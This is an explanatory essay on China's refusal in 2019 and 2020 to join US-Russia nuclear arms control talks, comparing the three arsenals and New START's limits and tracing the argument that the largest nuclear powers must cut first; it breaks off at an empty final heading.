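# China's refusal of three-way nuclear arms control, its arsenal growth since 2020, and the case for the leader cutting first

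## Three unequal arsenals and the treaties that limited two of them

Nuclear arms control is the limitation of nuclear weapons by agreement among the states that own them. For half a century it mostly involved the United States and the Soviet Union, succeeded by Russia in 1991. These countries built the great majority of the world's nuclear warheads and negotiated treaties that capped their strategic weapons, those with the range to strike the other side's homeland. China first tested a nuclear weapon in 1964 and kept a far smaller force. It has never joined any agreement to limit strategic arms, according to *The End of New START*, a fact sheet by the Nuclear Threat Initiative in Washington.

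In 2019 and 2020 the United States pressed China to join three-way nuclear arms control talks with itself and Russia. China refused, arguing that whoever holds the most of a dangerous capability must cut or restrain it before those with less have to accept limits (the "leader-first argument"). The disagreement continued after that US administration ended. Ahead of a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Outlook India (2026) described President Donald Trump as again seeking a treaty that includes China, and Beijing as again pointing to the size of its arsenal. China's arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones, but how much smaller depends on what one counts.

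### Deployed, stockpiled and retired warheads

The standard public estimates come from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The chapter counts warheads as deployed if they are on missiles or at bases with operational forces, such as bomber bases. Stored warheads are in central depots and need some preparation before use, such as fitting components and loading the warheads onto launchers. Deployed and stored warheads together make up the military stockpile. The total inventory also includes retired warheads, which have left the stockpile but are still waiting to be dismantled.

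The table shows SIPRI's estimates for January 2026. The ratios and the Chinese launcher total are calculated from those estimates. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a land-based missile that can reach another continent.

| Measure | United States | Russia | China | US to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed warheads | 1,770 | 1,796 | about 34 (very uncertain) | 52 to 1 |
| Military stockpile | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 | 6 to 1 |
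| Total inventory | 5,042 | 5,420 | 620 | 8 to 1 |
| ICBM launchers | 400 | 324 | 475 | 0.8 to 1 |

China looks almost unarmed in the first row, but its figure there, 34, is the least reliable in the table. China has traditionally kept its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime. Kristensen and Korda based the figure partly on US intelligence reports about missile units on alert and partly on private remarks by US officials about submarine patrols. If China loaded a few more submarines from its existing stockpile, the ratio would change a great deal.

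Deployed warhead counts also understate what the two larger powers could field. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 400 of the deployed American warheads are on ICBMs, 970 on submarines, 300 at bomber bases and 100 at air bases in Europe. The other 1,930 in the stockpile are in reserve, and many of them could go back onto missiles and aircraft. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, crews could load bombers within days or weeks, but submarines would take many months and ICBMs even longer. If both countries loaded as many warheads as possible, which the Federation's analysts consider highly unlikely, their deployed arsenals could nearly double.

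The total inventory errs in the other direction because it includes 1,342 American and 1,020 Russian retired warheads, while China has no known retired warheads. Dismantlement is slow. Kristensen and colleagues report that the United States dismantled 69 warheads in 2023, compared with an average of more than 1,000 a year in the 1990s. The military stockpile is therefore the fairest single measure of what each state could use in a long crisis. By that measure, the United States has about six times as many warheads as China, and Russia has about seven times as many.

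Unlike the other rows, the last row shows China ahead. It already has more ICBM launchers than either rival, though a launcher may be empty and a missile may not carry a warhead. SIPRI counts 320 silo launchers for one Chinese missile type and assigns them only 150 warheads. A claim about "the gap" therefore means little unless it is clear whether it refers to launchers, missiles or warheads.

### What New START limited, and how the two sides checked

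The United States and the Soviet Union began strategic arms talks after the Soviets had achieved rough parity in strategic forces, according to *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress. The talks produced a first agreement on offensive weapons in 1972, along with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against missiles. The START I treaty of 1991 brought much deeper cuts. The world total of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s, by NTI's figures, to roughly 12,000. Nearly all of this bargaining was between rough equals, so it offers little direct precedent for a state with a sixth of its rival's stockpile.

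The last treaty in the line was New START, which the two presidents signed in April 2010 and which expired on 5 February 2026. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2010) sets out three ceilings for each side:

- 1,550 deployed strategic warheads;
- 700 deployed ICBMs, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers;
- 800 launchers and heavy bombers, whether deployed or not.

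The third ceiling stopped either country from keeping a large pool of empty launchers that it could fill at short notice. Within the ceilings, each side could choose its own mix of forces and replace old weapons with new ones.

The counting rules were partly artificial. For missiles, the parties counted the actual re-entry vehicles, the cones that each carry one warhead back through the atmosphere. A heavy bomber counted as one warhead even though it could carry 16 to 20. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that neither country normally keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers, so an inspector would have found nothing to count. These rules also make the official figures lower than independent estimates. In its last public declaration, the United States reported 1,419 warheads on 662 deployed missiles and bombers as of March 2023. Independent researchers count about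 1,770 because they include the weapons stored at bomber bases and the bombs in Europe.

The treaty did not limit warheads in storage, American missile defence programmes, or shorter-range, non-strategic weapons, of which Russia has almost 1,800.

To allow verification, each government first gave the other a database of its missiles, launchers and bombers, with their locations, and then sent notices when anything changed. Russia, for example, had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory at Votkinsk. Every missile and bomber carried a unique identifier. Each side also watched the other with its own satellites and other technical means, and both promised not to interfere with that monitoring or conceal weapons from it.

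Inspectors then checked the declarations up to 18 times a year, at short notice. Up to ten of these inspections were at active bases, where the visiting team picked one missile and counted its re-entry vehicles. The hosts could cover the vehicles with shrouds as long as the number remained clear. The other eight were at sites that held only non-deployed systems. Before the arrangement broke down, the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,017 notifications, according to Kristensen and colleagues. Both governments stopped inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. This soon made compliance harder to verify. Washington detected no large Russian breach of the limits after that, but NTI notes that in three successive annual reports the State Department could not confirm that Russia was keeping to the warhead ceiling.

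New START bound only its two signatories, though in the preamble they expressed a non-binding wish to expand the process in future to "a multilateral approach". The same limits would not have forced China to cut its arsenal and would have left it room to grow. China's entire stockpile is 40 per cent of the 1,550 warheads that each signatory could deploy, and its ICBM and submarine launchers come to about 547 on SIPRI's figures, below the ceiling of 800. China would, however, have had to give up secrecy by handing over lists of missiles and their locations and letting foreign officers inspect its bases.

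### The duty that covers all three

China does have one treaty obligation on nuclear arms control, under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which divides its members into states with and without nuclear weapons. *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the text published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China tested a device in 1964, so it belongs to that group, along with the United States, Russia, Britain and France.

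Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty commits "each of the Parties" to pursue negotiations in good faith on an early end to the nuclear arms race, on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty on general and complete disarmament under international control. This duty applies equally to China, the United States, Russia, and states without nuclear weapons. The article sets no numbers, no deadline beyond "at an early date", no order in which states must act, and no required format, such as three-way talks.

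That silence leaves room for both governments' arguments. An American official can argue that refusing to negotiate while building more weapons is hard to square with a duty to negotiate in good faith. A Chinese official can answer that good faith requires the most from the states with the most to cut, and that the United States and Russia themselves cited Article VI when they signed New START. Lawyers have not settled the matter. *The Meaning of Article VI*, a legal study, treats the nature and exact scope of the article's obligations as uncertain. The article does rule out the position that disarmament is no concern of a smaller nuclear power. China does not take that position, but it disputes when its turn comes.

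### Why a small arsenal depends on surviving the first blow

In the 2025 white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, published by its State Council Information Office, China pledges not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances", and never to use or threaten to use them against states or zones without nuclear weapons.

A state that means to keep such a pledge must be able to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack, which strategists call a second-strike capability. It deters because an attacker who expects certain retaliation gains nothing by striking first. The capability is hard to achieve because some weapons must survive the attack, orders must reach their crews, and the warheads must then get through any defences the attacker has. Submarines and mobile launchers help because they are hard to find.

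Missile defence bears on the last of these steps, and simple arithmetic shows why it weighs more on a small force than on a large one. Let N be the number of warheads a state has ready on long-range missiles, s the share that survives a first attack, and D the number that the attacker's defences can stop. The number that arrive is then

N × s − D

or zero, if the result is negative. Take an invented case in which one warhead in ten survives and the defences can stop 20. A state with 1,500 warheads has 150 left and lands 130 of them. A state with 200 has 20 left and lands none. The same shield that costs the large power an eighth of its retaliation takes away all of the small one's.

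Real missile defences stop only some incoming warheads, decoys confuse them, and nobody knows in advance how well they will perform. This uncertainty makes matters worse for the smaller state, because its cautious planners have to assume that the defences work well. Cautious planners on the other side assume that they work badly, so each side can sincerely believe the other has the advantage.

Under the formula, a worried government can raise s with better hiding places, earlier warning or faster launch; lower D with missiles that evade interceptors; or raise N. The State Council Information Office lists survivability, early warning, rapid response and missile penetration among China's aims, which covers the first two options, and maintains that China keeps its forces at the "minimum level" that national security requires. But that minimum changes with the rival's defences. In the invented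 case, a state that wanted ten warheads to arrive would need 100 if its rival had no defences and 300 if the rival could stop 20. A government could therefore triple its arsenal and still plausibly call it the minimum. Outsiders cannot test such a claim without knowing how much damage the government thinks it must be able to inflict, which China does not publish.

In the preamble to New START, Washington and Moscow recognised that the link between offensive and defensive weapons "will become more important as strategic nuclear arms are reduced". They added that existing defences did not undermine the effectiveness of their own forces, of up to 1,550 deployed warheads each, but made no such finding for a country with a few hundred. No treaty has limited American missile defences since the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, and the Trump administration now plans a multi-layered shield,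 partly based in space, called Golden Dome. Analysts at the Federation of American Scientists consider such a shield incompatible with accepted mutual vulnerability, in which each side knows that the other can always retaliate. They suggest that its more ambitious parts are one thing the United States could trade for Chinese concessions.

This complicates any demand that the strongest state go first. American warhead cuts might do little to reassure Beijing if American defences grew at the same time, and Chinese restraint in warheads might do little to reassure Washington while China has more launchers than the United States. The two governments would have to agree on what counts as restraint before they could usefully argue about who should go first. A similar argument has now begun over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The United States leads China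 there too, and the question is again whether the leader must restrain itself first.

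## The American push for three-way talks in 2019 and 2020, and China's answers

The American campaign for three-way talks began as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty was ending. The 1987 treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under it, but Washington later accused Russia of secretly fielding a cruise missile that broke the ban. The United States announced its withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

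China had never joined the INF Treaty. Ramesh Thakur of the Australian National University writes in The Japan Times that about 95 per cent of China's missiles had ranges the treaty forbade to the United States and Russia, and that Beijing turned down requests to save the treaty by joining it. Fu Cong, then head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's arms control department, nonetheless expressed "deep regret" at the American withdrawal and called it unilateralism in *Briefing by Mr. Fu Cong* (2019), published by the ministry. He also warned governments in the region not to host the missiles that the United States was now free to deploy.

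### A demand without terms, 2019

On 10 April 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the administration wanted to include China in New START. Wu Riqiang (2019), a Chinese arms control scholar, writes in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that Trump reportedly then ordered officials to prepare a push for more ambitious agreements with Russia and China. On 3 May Trump claimed that he had already spoken to the Chinese and that they "very much would like to be a part of that deal". The Arms Control Association's *China's Stance on Nuclear Arms Control and New START* contrasts this claim with Foreign Ministry spokesman Geng Shuang's statement on 16 July that China would not join a "so-called China-U.S.-Russia trilateral disarmament negotiation".

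American officials asked for different things. Pompeo spoke of adding China to an existing treaty. John Bolton, the national security adviser, objected to two-party treaties because they left China free to build without limit. The White House wanted a new agreement that would also cover weapons outside New START, such as Russia's shorter-range arsenal. New START had less than two years left to run. Under Secretary of State Andrea Thompson told senators in May that the administration had not decided whether to extend it, The Washington Times (2019) reported. Bolton said in an interview published in June that an extension was unlikely.

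China declined an invitation to join American and Russian diplomats in Geneva that July. George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace had been searching press reports and asking officials what Washington would offer China in return for taking part. In *What's in it for China?*, he wrote that he had found no sign that anyone in the US government had worked this out, let alone agreed on it (Perkovich, 2019).

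### What including China would have meant

Thomas Countryman, a former acting under secretary of state who chaired the Arms Control Association's board, testified before a House subcommittee on 25 July 2019. In his written testimony, *Russia, China, Arms Control, and the Value of New START* (Countryman, 2019), he asked which limit China was supposed to accept. If China accepted the same ceiling as the United States and Russia, he wrote, Washington would be "giving our blessing to a five-fold increase" in China's weapons. If the United States and Russia instead cut to China's level, which he put at a little over 300 warheads, the risk of nuclear war would fall, but he considered such cuts unachievable for political and security reasons.

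Countryman's "five-fold" comes from comparing China's whole stockpile with New START's ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads. The Arms Control Association calculated that under the treaty's counting rules, China would have had only about 20 warheads, one for each of its nuclear-capable bombers. Under Countryman's second option, the United States and Russia would each have had to remove nearly four-fifths of their deployed warheads, most recently declared at 1,365 and 1,461 respectively.

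Robert Gates, a former defence secretary, reached a similar conclusion the following year. He supported extending New START and thought including China was a good idea in theory. But he said China had no incentive to take part, and that an agreement giving it equal numbers would have to authorise a dramatic Chinese buildup.

Thakur saw only two options, lower numbers for China or equal numbers for all three countries, and thought it would be very hard to win agreement on either. Daryl Kimball, the Arms Control Association's executive director, suggested a more specific plan than any the administration put forward. The United States and Russia would first extend New START. He argued that it would then be reasonable to ask China to freeze its arsenal for as long as the other two continued to reduce theirs. This would have left China with the smallest force, but Beijing could have pressed the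 larger powers to keep reducing by threatening to end its freeze.

Some Chinese experts were more open to talks than their government. Wu called the American idea "odd" and thought a formal three-way treaty extremely unlikely. He still wanted the three governments to acknowledge that each was vulnerable to the others, discuss missile defences together with offensive weapons, and work towards a joint pledge of no first use. He also criticised China's secrecy, which he attributed to political and cultural traditions rather than security needs. He saw inspections on the New START model differently, because China protects its weapons by hiding and moving them. These two positions are compatible, because a government can publish how many warheads it has without showing foreign officers where they are.

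Li Bin, a professor at Tsinghua University and a senior fellow at Carnegie, argued that China should consider joining if a new treaty counted total arsenals instead of deployed weapons. He thought such a treaty would show the commitment to disarmament that China expected of the two larger powers.

The boldest suggestion came from a nuclear expert in Beijing whom Perkovich interviewed but did not name. US intelligence was predicting that China would at least double its stockpile within a decade, which the expert took to mean about 600 warheads. He thought China should attend the talks and ask the United States and Russia to cut to 600 warheads each, in return for a Chinese promise not to build up to that number. Wu put the military stockpiles at 3,800 American and 4,350 Russian warheads, so each country would have had to give up about 85 per cent. Perkovich replied that neither government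 would consider it. The expert knew this and wanted them to refuse in public. He doubted that China's leaders would try, because they feared that agreeing to one American demand would bring more.

The same expert was sceptical of the intelligence forecast and said that earlier projections had always been far too high. This forecast did not prove too high, and China's stockpile passed his hypothetical 600 in less than seven years.

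### Billingslea's terms and the empty seats in Vienna

China's Foreign Ministry refused again on 22 January 2020, when Geng said the United States "constantly makes an issue of China" to escape its own responsibility for disarmament. On 10 April Trump appointed a special envoy, Marshall Billingslea, to negotiate a three-way deal, as Reif and Bugos (2020) reported in *Trump Appoints Special Arms Control Envoy*. Billingslea had spent the previous three years at the Treasury, working on financial pressure against American adversaries.

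He explained his aims on 21 May at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, in an interview published as *Special Presidential Envoy Marshall Billingslea on the Future of Nuclear Arms Control* (Morrison, 2020). He wanted the next agreement to cover all three countries' nuclear warheads, including stored warheads and those on shorter-range weapons, and to have stronger verification than New START. He also wanted Russia to help bring China into the talks. This was the clearest version of the American request so far, and it met Li's condition that a treaty count whole arsenals. But Billingslea did not say how many warheads each country would be allowed to keep.

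When his host asked what China would want from the United States, Billingslea said he was more interested in what China needed to do. He said that China would be seen as a great power if it sat down with the two leading nuclear powers. He did not expect any limits on American missile defences, and he warned that the United States knew how to "spend the adversary into oblivion" if there had to be a race. *On Arms Control, Little Reason for Optimism*, an American commentary republished by the Luxembourg Forum, concluded that he had offered nothing that might change Beijing's mind. That seems right, since recognition was a poor substitute for talks about missile defences.

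Billingslea based his case mainly on the expected growth of China's arsenal. He cited the intelligence forecast that it would at least double and said that Beijing wanted "a form of nuclear parity" with the United States and Russia, without specifying whether he meant stockpiles, deployed warheads or launchers. He also cited an article in which the editor of *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called for 1,000 warheads, and argued that no editor could publish this without senior party approval. The article was weak evidence of a government plan. Tong Zhao, a Chinese nuclear analyst, publicly disagreed with the editor and warned that a large expansion would damage China's image and its interest in stability.

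On 8 June Billingslea invited China to talks with Russia in Vienna. China's Foreign Ministry declined the next day, but a State Department statement on 19 June still publicized the invitation (RFE/RL, *U.S., Russia To Hold Arms Talks Next Week*, 2020). Just before the talks opened on 22 June, Billingslea tweeted a photograph of the table with Chinese flags in front of empty seats and called China "a no-show". In reply, Fu wished the Americans luck with extending New START and asked "how LOW you can go". Chinese spokesman Zhao Lijian pointed out that the flags had the wrong design.

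The day after the talks, Billingslea told reporters that China had an "obligation" to negotiate with the United States and Russia and had "stood up the entire world", as AFP reported in *China has an 'obligation' to join nuclear arms talks* (2020). The claim of an obligation was a serious one, and he based it on Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

He also said Washington would consider extending New START only if there was progress towards an agreement that included China, covered all warheads and had strong verification. *No Progress Toward Extending New START* (Reif and Bugos, 2020) notes that the administration still had no concrete proposal for what arms control with China should achieve and had not said what it would concede. Russia was ready to extend the treaty without conditions and refused to pressure Beijing. If China did join, Moscow wanted Britain and France included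 too. Jens Stoltenberg, the NATO secretary-general, agreed that China should take part, but said New START should be extended if no such deal was reached.

### Fu Cong's condition and the American "welcome"

On 8 July Fu told journalists in Beijing that China would be "happy to participate the next day" if the United States was ready to come down to China's level, but added that everyone knew this would not happen. This was the most quoted Chinese answer of the dispute. CNN's *China says it won't join nuclear talks* also reports that he called the three-way negotiation a "hoax".

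Fu based his argument on a gap of 20 to 1, using think-tank estimates of about 5,800 American warheads, according to *Demand for trilateral nuclear talks 'unrealistic'* (Zhou, 2020) in *China Daily*. The 5,800 figure was the total inventory, whereas the ratio in military stockpiles was about 13 to 1 on the numbers Wu had used. At that ratio, the United States would still have had to give up some 92 per cent of its stockpile to meet Fu's condition.

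Fu was still willing to discuss strategic stability and nuclear risks among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which are China, the United States, Russia, Britain and France. He said China would keep a minimum deterrent and its no-first-use pledge but would also modernise its forces, and he refused to discuss its plans for them. The Associated Press (2020) reported his complaint that American missile defences in Asia, and talk of putting medium-range missiles there, threatened China.

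American officials treated the remark as an opening. Billingslea told an online forum the same day that it sounded "a little like we're pre-negotiating". On 9 July the State Department welcomed what it called China's "commitment to engage in arms control negotiations", announced another invitation to Vienna and recommended that China also meet Russia separately. The Chinese embassy in Washington answered that China had "no interest" in joining, CNN reported. On 10 July Zhao said the American statement reminded him of a Chinese idiom about "a bright person who plays dumb" and called the whole proposal "political tricks", according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian's Regular Press Conference on July 10, 2020*.

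Fu's full remarks contradict the State Department's reading. He had set a condition that he expected the United States to reject, and in the same briefing he called it unrealistic to expect China to join. The Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Arms Control Working Groups Meet* likewise found no change in China's long-standing position. Still, Zhao's version of the condition was softer than Fu's. He asked the United States to extend New START and then "further drastically reduce" its stockpile, which would "create conditions" for others to join, and a drastic reduction could stop well short of equality. American officials might have asked Beijing how large a cut it had in mind, but their public replies concentrated on getting China to join the talks.

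### From a three-way treaty to a freeze with Russia

The American position then began to soften. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, complained on 10 July that Washington had put nothing in writing about bringing in other countries. American and Russian experts met in Vienna from 27 to 30 July to discuss space, nuclear doctrine and verification. On the last day, Trump told reporters that China was "a much lesser nuclear power" than Russia, and that the United States would deal with Russia first, after which the two could "go to China together". This was close to the order Beijing had been demanding, although Trump did not promise the large American cuts that Beijing also wanted.

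In public, both governments kept to their positions. Cui Tiankai, China's ambassador in Washington, said in August that it was "not yet the right time" for his country to join. On 9 October the American ambassador Robert Wood told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that a negotiating table was waiting with "three chairs around it". In his address, *United Nations First Committee (Disarmament and International Security) General Debate Speech* (Wood, 2020), he asked other governments to call openly for three-way talks. He also compared China's buildup with the COVID-19 pandemic and accused China of seeking a "free pass", which was unlikely to persuade it to join.

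Geng, by then a diplomat at the UN, replied to the same committee on 12 October. He called the demand "unfair, unreasonable and infeasible" and said China would "never participate in such a negotiation". Xinhua's *Asking China to participate in 'trilateral arms control negotiation' infeasible* (2020) also reports that he insisted China was not avoiding its responsibility for disarmament. Three days later, Fu repeated his July condition almost word for word in an interview with the Russian newspaper *Kommersant*, as CGTN reported in *China has transparent and defensive strategy, it's not a nuclear threat* (2020).

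By then the real bargaining was between Washington and Moscow. In mid-October Russia proposed extending New START for one year. The United States refused unless both countries also froze their total numbers of warheads, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Rejects Any Involvement in Nuclear Arms Limitation Talks* (2020). In a speech on 17 November, published as *Arms Control and the New START Treaty* (Billingslea, 2020), the envoy said that President Vladimir Putin had accepted such a cap in public but that Russia would not settle what counted as a warhead or how many the cap should allow. Billingslea wanted both points settled, an exchange of data and a plan for verification before any extension. China's participation was no longer a condition of extending New START, but he said any future agreement that left China out would be "a complete failure".

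When Trump left office on 20 January 2021, the matter was unresolved and New START had 16 days left. Before it expired, President Joe Biden's new administration and the Russian government extended it for the full five years, without a freeze and without including China.

### The dispute over American motives

Fu called the invitation a ploy. He argued that Washington was demanding something China was sure to refuse in order to create an excuse to leave New START and gain "a free hand in seeking military superiority". Countryman had made a similar accusation a year before. He told the subcommittee that the plan was a "deliberate poison pill" for killing the treaty, according to the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Russia and Arms Control* (2019). He inferred this partly from the timing, since nobody could negotiate a three-way agreement before February 2021, and partly from Bolton's hostility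 to arms control treaties.

The administration dropped its demand for Chinese participation several months before New START was due to expire, and offered an extension that needed no Chinese signature. This counts against the accusation that China was only a pretext for letting the treaty lapse. The administration may still have wanted that outcome, because its new condition, a cap on all warheads, was also very hard to meet. Billingslea himself described such a cap as "unprecedented", and he turned down the extra year in which the two sides could have worked out the details. In the same speech he dismissed New START's verification as "pure folly". The election removed the conditions, and nobody can know whether a re-elected Trump would have let the treaty lapse.

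Some of this behaviour looks more like an attempt at leverage over Russia. Billingslea said in May that the Russians needed an extension of New START "in their own minds" and that he expected them to bring China into the talks in exchange. Countryman recalled advising Russia's deputy foreign minister in 2017 to seek an early extension, before someone in either capital decided to use it as a bargaining chip. The tactic may have helped to win Putin's agreement in principle to a warhead cap, but it won no concessions from China, which did not need New START and so had no reason to give anything up to preserve it.

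American officials defended the invitation as the only way to prevent a three-way arms race. Christopher Ford, an assistant secretary of state, gave this as the first reason for the policy in the New Paradigms Forum's *Arms Control and International Security Since January 2017*. Representative Adam Kinzinger, the senior Republican at the 2019 hearing, took a milder position: he wanted broader negotiations that included China and also supported the administration's efforts on an extension.

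The officials were right about where China's arsenal was going. Fu had dismissed talk of a rapid buildup, but the stockpile has since roughly doubled. Billingslea reminded senators in *Arms Race 2.0* (Billingslea, 2025) that he had warned them in 2020 of a "massive increase". That does not mean demanding three-way talks was a good response. Many critics of the demand also feared a Chinese buildup. In FP4A's *Statement on the Expiration of New START* (2026), Countryman warned of a three-way race more costly and dangerous than the Cold War's. He and the officials differed over whether to put the existing limits on Russia at risk while waiting for China. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, argued in the same statement that it would be better to keep Russia limited while Washington prepared for the Chinese threat. The 2021 extension kept Russia limited for a time,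 and it did not lose the United States an agreement with China, since none was in sight.

A government that badly wanted to slow China's buildup would also be expected to offer something in return. Instead, the administration ruled out limits on missile defence, and by November Billingslea was urging it to field new ground-launched missiles by 2023, "even more so for China" than for Russia. Most plausibly, officials were sincerely alarmed by the buildup but had never decided what they would give up to stop it. Beijing had trouble telling this from a trick, and Tong Zhao reported that China saw the American push as "purely insincere, hypocritical, and hostile".

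Perkovich's contact had recommended in 2019 that China ask for the American numbers, but its diplomats did not go to Vienna to do so. Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists thought that by quietly declining, Beijing had also lost a chance to explain its comparatively restrained nuclear policies to the world. Staying away did spare China from being pressed in the talks about its plans for its own arsenal. The Jamestown Foundation's analyst predicted in 2020 that China would keep resisting limits until its strategic forces had reached or approached parity with those of the United States and Russia. Chinese officials denied that this was their aim, but the only numerical condition they had set for joining was equality.

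## The argument that the largest arsenals must cut first

In June 1982, Foreign Minister Huang Hua told the UN General Assembly that China would accept limits on its nuclear weapons if the United States and the Soviet Union first halved theirs and stopped developing new ones. By 2020, Fu Cong wanted the United States to come down to China's level, a steeper demand than Huang's. Both men argued that the largest nuclear powers should cut first. How much the United States would have to cut depends on the version of that argument and the reason given for it.

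### Fairness and security

Chinese officials give two kinds of reason for the same order of cuts. One is about fairness:

1. The United States and Russia built most of the world's nuclear weapons, and their rivalry created most of the nuclear danger.
2. States that created a danger owe the first step towards removing it.
3. So the United States and Russia should cut before anyone asks smaller nuclear powers to accept limits.

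The other is about security:

4. A small arsenal deters an attack only if enough of it would survive and reach its targets.
5. A cap on a small arsenal, or full transparency about it, makes it easier to destroy while its rivals keep large ones.
6. No state has to accept a limit that leaves it less secure.
7. So the larger powers must cut far enough to remove that danger before a smaller one accepts limits.

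From 3 and 7 it follows that China may decline limits until the United States and Russia have made deep cuts.

Huang used both strands in his speech, which is in the UN General Assembly's official record, *8th Plenary Meeting* (1982). He said the superpowers bore "the primary responsibility for disarmament" because they had the greatest arsenals and their rivalry threatened peace. He also insisted that no disarmament measure should endanger any state's security. Charles Haughey, the Irish prime minister, had also made the fairness argument earlier that morning, telling the Assembly that the militarily powerful had the primary responsibility to disarm.

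Huang then asked whether stronger states should cut to protect weaker ones, or whether everyone should cut equally and at the same time. The formula for a second strike, N × s − D, shows why a small power would object to equal cuts. In the earlier hypothetical example, where one warhead in ten survives and the defences can stop 20, a state with 300 warheads lands ten. If every state halves its arsenal, 15 of this state's 150 warheads survive and the defences stop them all. A state that started with 1,500 has 750 left and still lands 55. The attacker's halved force would probably destroy a smaller share of the small state's warheads, but that state would land ten again only if its survival rate doubled to one in five.

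The case against transparency is similar. An attacker who does not know whether a state has 200 warheads or 400 must plan for 400, and a state with 200 that publishes its number loses that protection. *China's Atomic Pessimism and the Future of Arms Control* (Hiim and Trøan, 2021) found that Chinese strategists feared that more transparency would weaken their deterrent. Many of them saw American calls for arms control as a trap to lock in US nuclear superiority. *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (Gallagher, 2019) disputes the common American view that China simply prefers secrecy. It argues that Chinese officials care more about a rival's intentions than its numbers, so they attach great weight to pledges such as no first use. They accept verification as part of a treaty but resist disclosure outside one.

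A state with 620 warheads reveals much less by announcing its total than a state with 200 would. The objection to publishing the total therefore weakens as the arsenal grows, though hiding the missiles themselves matters whatever the arsenal's size.

The fairness and security arguments also call for different American concessions. Destroying a retired warhead counts towards fairness because the United States built it, but the warhead poses no threat to Chinese missiles. Interceptors and accurate conventional missiles do, as the strategists cited by Hiim and Trøan complain, and a treaty that cut only nuclear warheads would leave those weapons in place. Washington could therefore make deep cuts that seemed fair to most governments without addressing Beijing's security worry.

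As stated, the argument can justify a larger Chinese arsenal only on security grounds and as far as survival requires. Its fairness claim establishes only who should cut first.

### From halving to "drastic" reductions

In 1971, Qiao Guanhua used the People's Republic of China's first speech to the United Nations General Assembly to call on both superpowers to pledge no first use of nuclear weapons, according to *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking*, a Carnegie Endowment volume. He described the pledge, which would not have required either country to give up any warheads, as a test of their "genuine desire for disarmament".

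The *Final Document of the Tenth Special Session of the General Assembly*, adopted in 1978 at the UN's first special session on disarmament, placed a "special responsibility" for nuclear disarmament on all the nuclear-weapon states, and in particular on those with the most important arsenals. Another paragraph gave the nuclear-weapon states as a group "the primary responsibility". China therefore bore both responsibilities, even if its share was smaller.

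In the 1978 text, member states asked Washington and Moscow to finish their current strategic arms talks and then move promptly to significant reductions. They also called for the urgent start of further negotiations among the nuclear-weapon states, and they did not say that the others could wait until the superpowers had cut.

Huang supplied that missing step four years later, on 11 June 1982, first as a list of measures and then as a promise by his government. If the United States and the Soviet Union stopped "testing, improving or manufacturing nuclear weapons" and reduced all types of their nuclear weapons and delivery systems by 50 per cent, China would then join all the other nuclear states in undertaking to stop developing and producing nuclear weapons, and would go on to reduce and finally destroy them. The reductions would follow "an agreed scale and procedure".

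Under this wording, the superpowers had to stop improving their weapons as well as halve their arsenals. China promised to act together with the other nuclear states, so Britain and France would also have had to take part. In the same speech, Huang endorsed strict international verification with sanctions for violators, which went further than China's later statements on transparency.

*Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* describes this as China's first concrete package of proposals on nuclear disarmament. Three days before the speech, the CIA's *China at the UN* predicted that China would question the superpowers' sincerity and use the session to "curry favor" with the Third World. Huang did attack both superpowers at length, especially the Soviet Union. But the offer could still have been serious even if it was made to please an audience, and it contained a figure that Washington and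 Moscow could have tested.

China kept the order of cuts in later statements but dropped the figure. In a position statement on nuclear disarmament, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs provides for the other nuclear powers to join multilateral talks "when conditions are ripe" and opposes global missile defences. At meetings of NPT members, China has asked the United States and Russia to resume New START and negotiate a successor. Fu's condition of July 2020 brought back a number of sorts, since "China's level" referred to a real quantity.

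The white paper of November 2025 returned to the vaguer form. China's State Council Information Office wrote that countries with the largest arsenals should fulfil their "special and primary responsibilities" and "continue to make drastic and substantive reductions". The reductions should be verifiable, irreversible and legally binding. All nuclear-weapon states should then join multilateral negotiations, again "when conditions are ripe". By writing "continue", the office concedes that the two larger powers have already made cuts. The paper gives no figure or date and does not list the conditions. It applies both "special" and "primary" to the responsibilities of the states with the largest arsenals, whereas the General Assembly in 1978 had applied both words to those of all five nuclear-weapon states.

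Over these four decades China set stricter conditions and offered less in return. In 1982 it would have committed to stop producing nuclear weapons and reduce its arsenal if the United States and the Soviet Union had first halved their arsenals and halted production. Fu offered only to take part in talks, and only if the United States first gave up more than nine-tenths of its stockpile. In the white paper China also offered talks, at a time it would presumably decide for itself.

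### How large a cut would be enough

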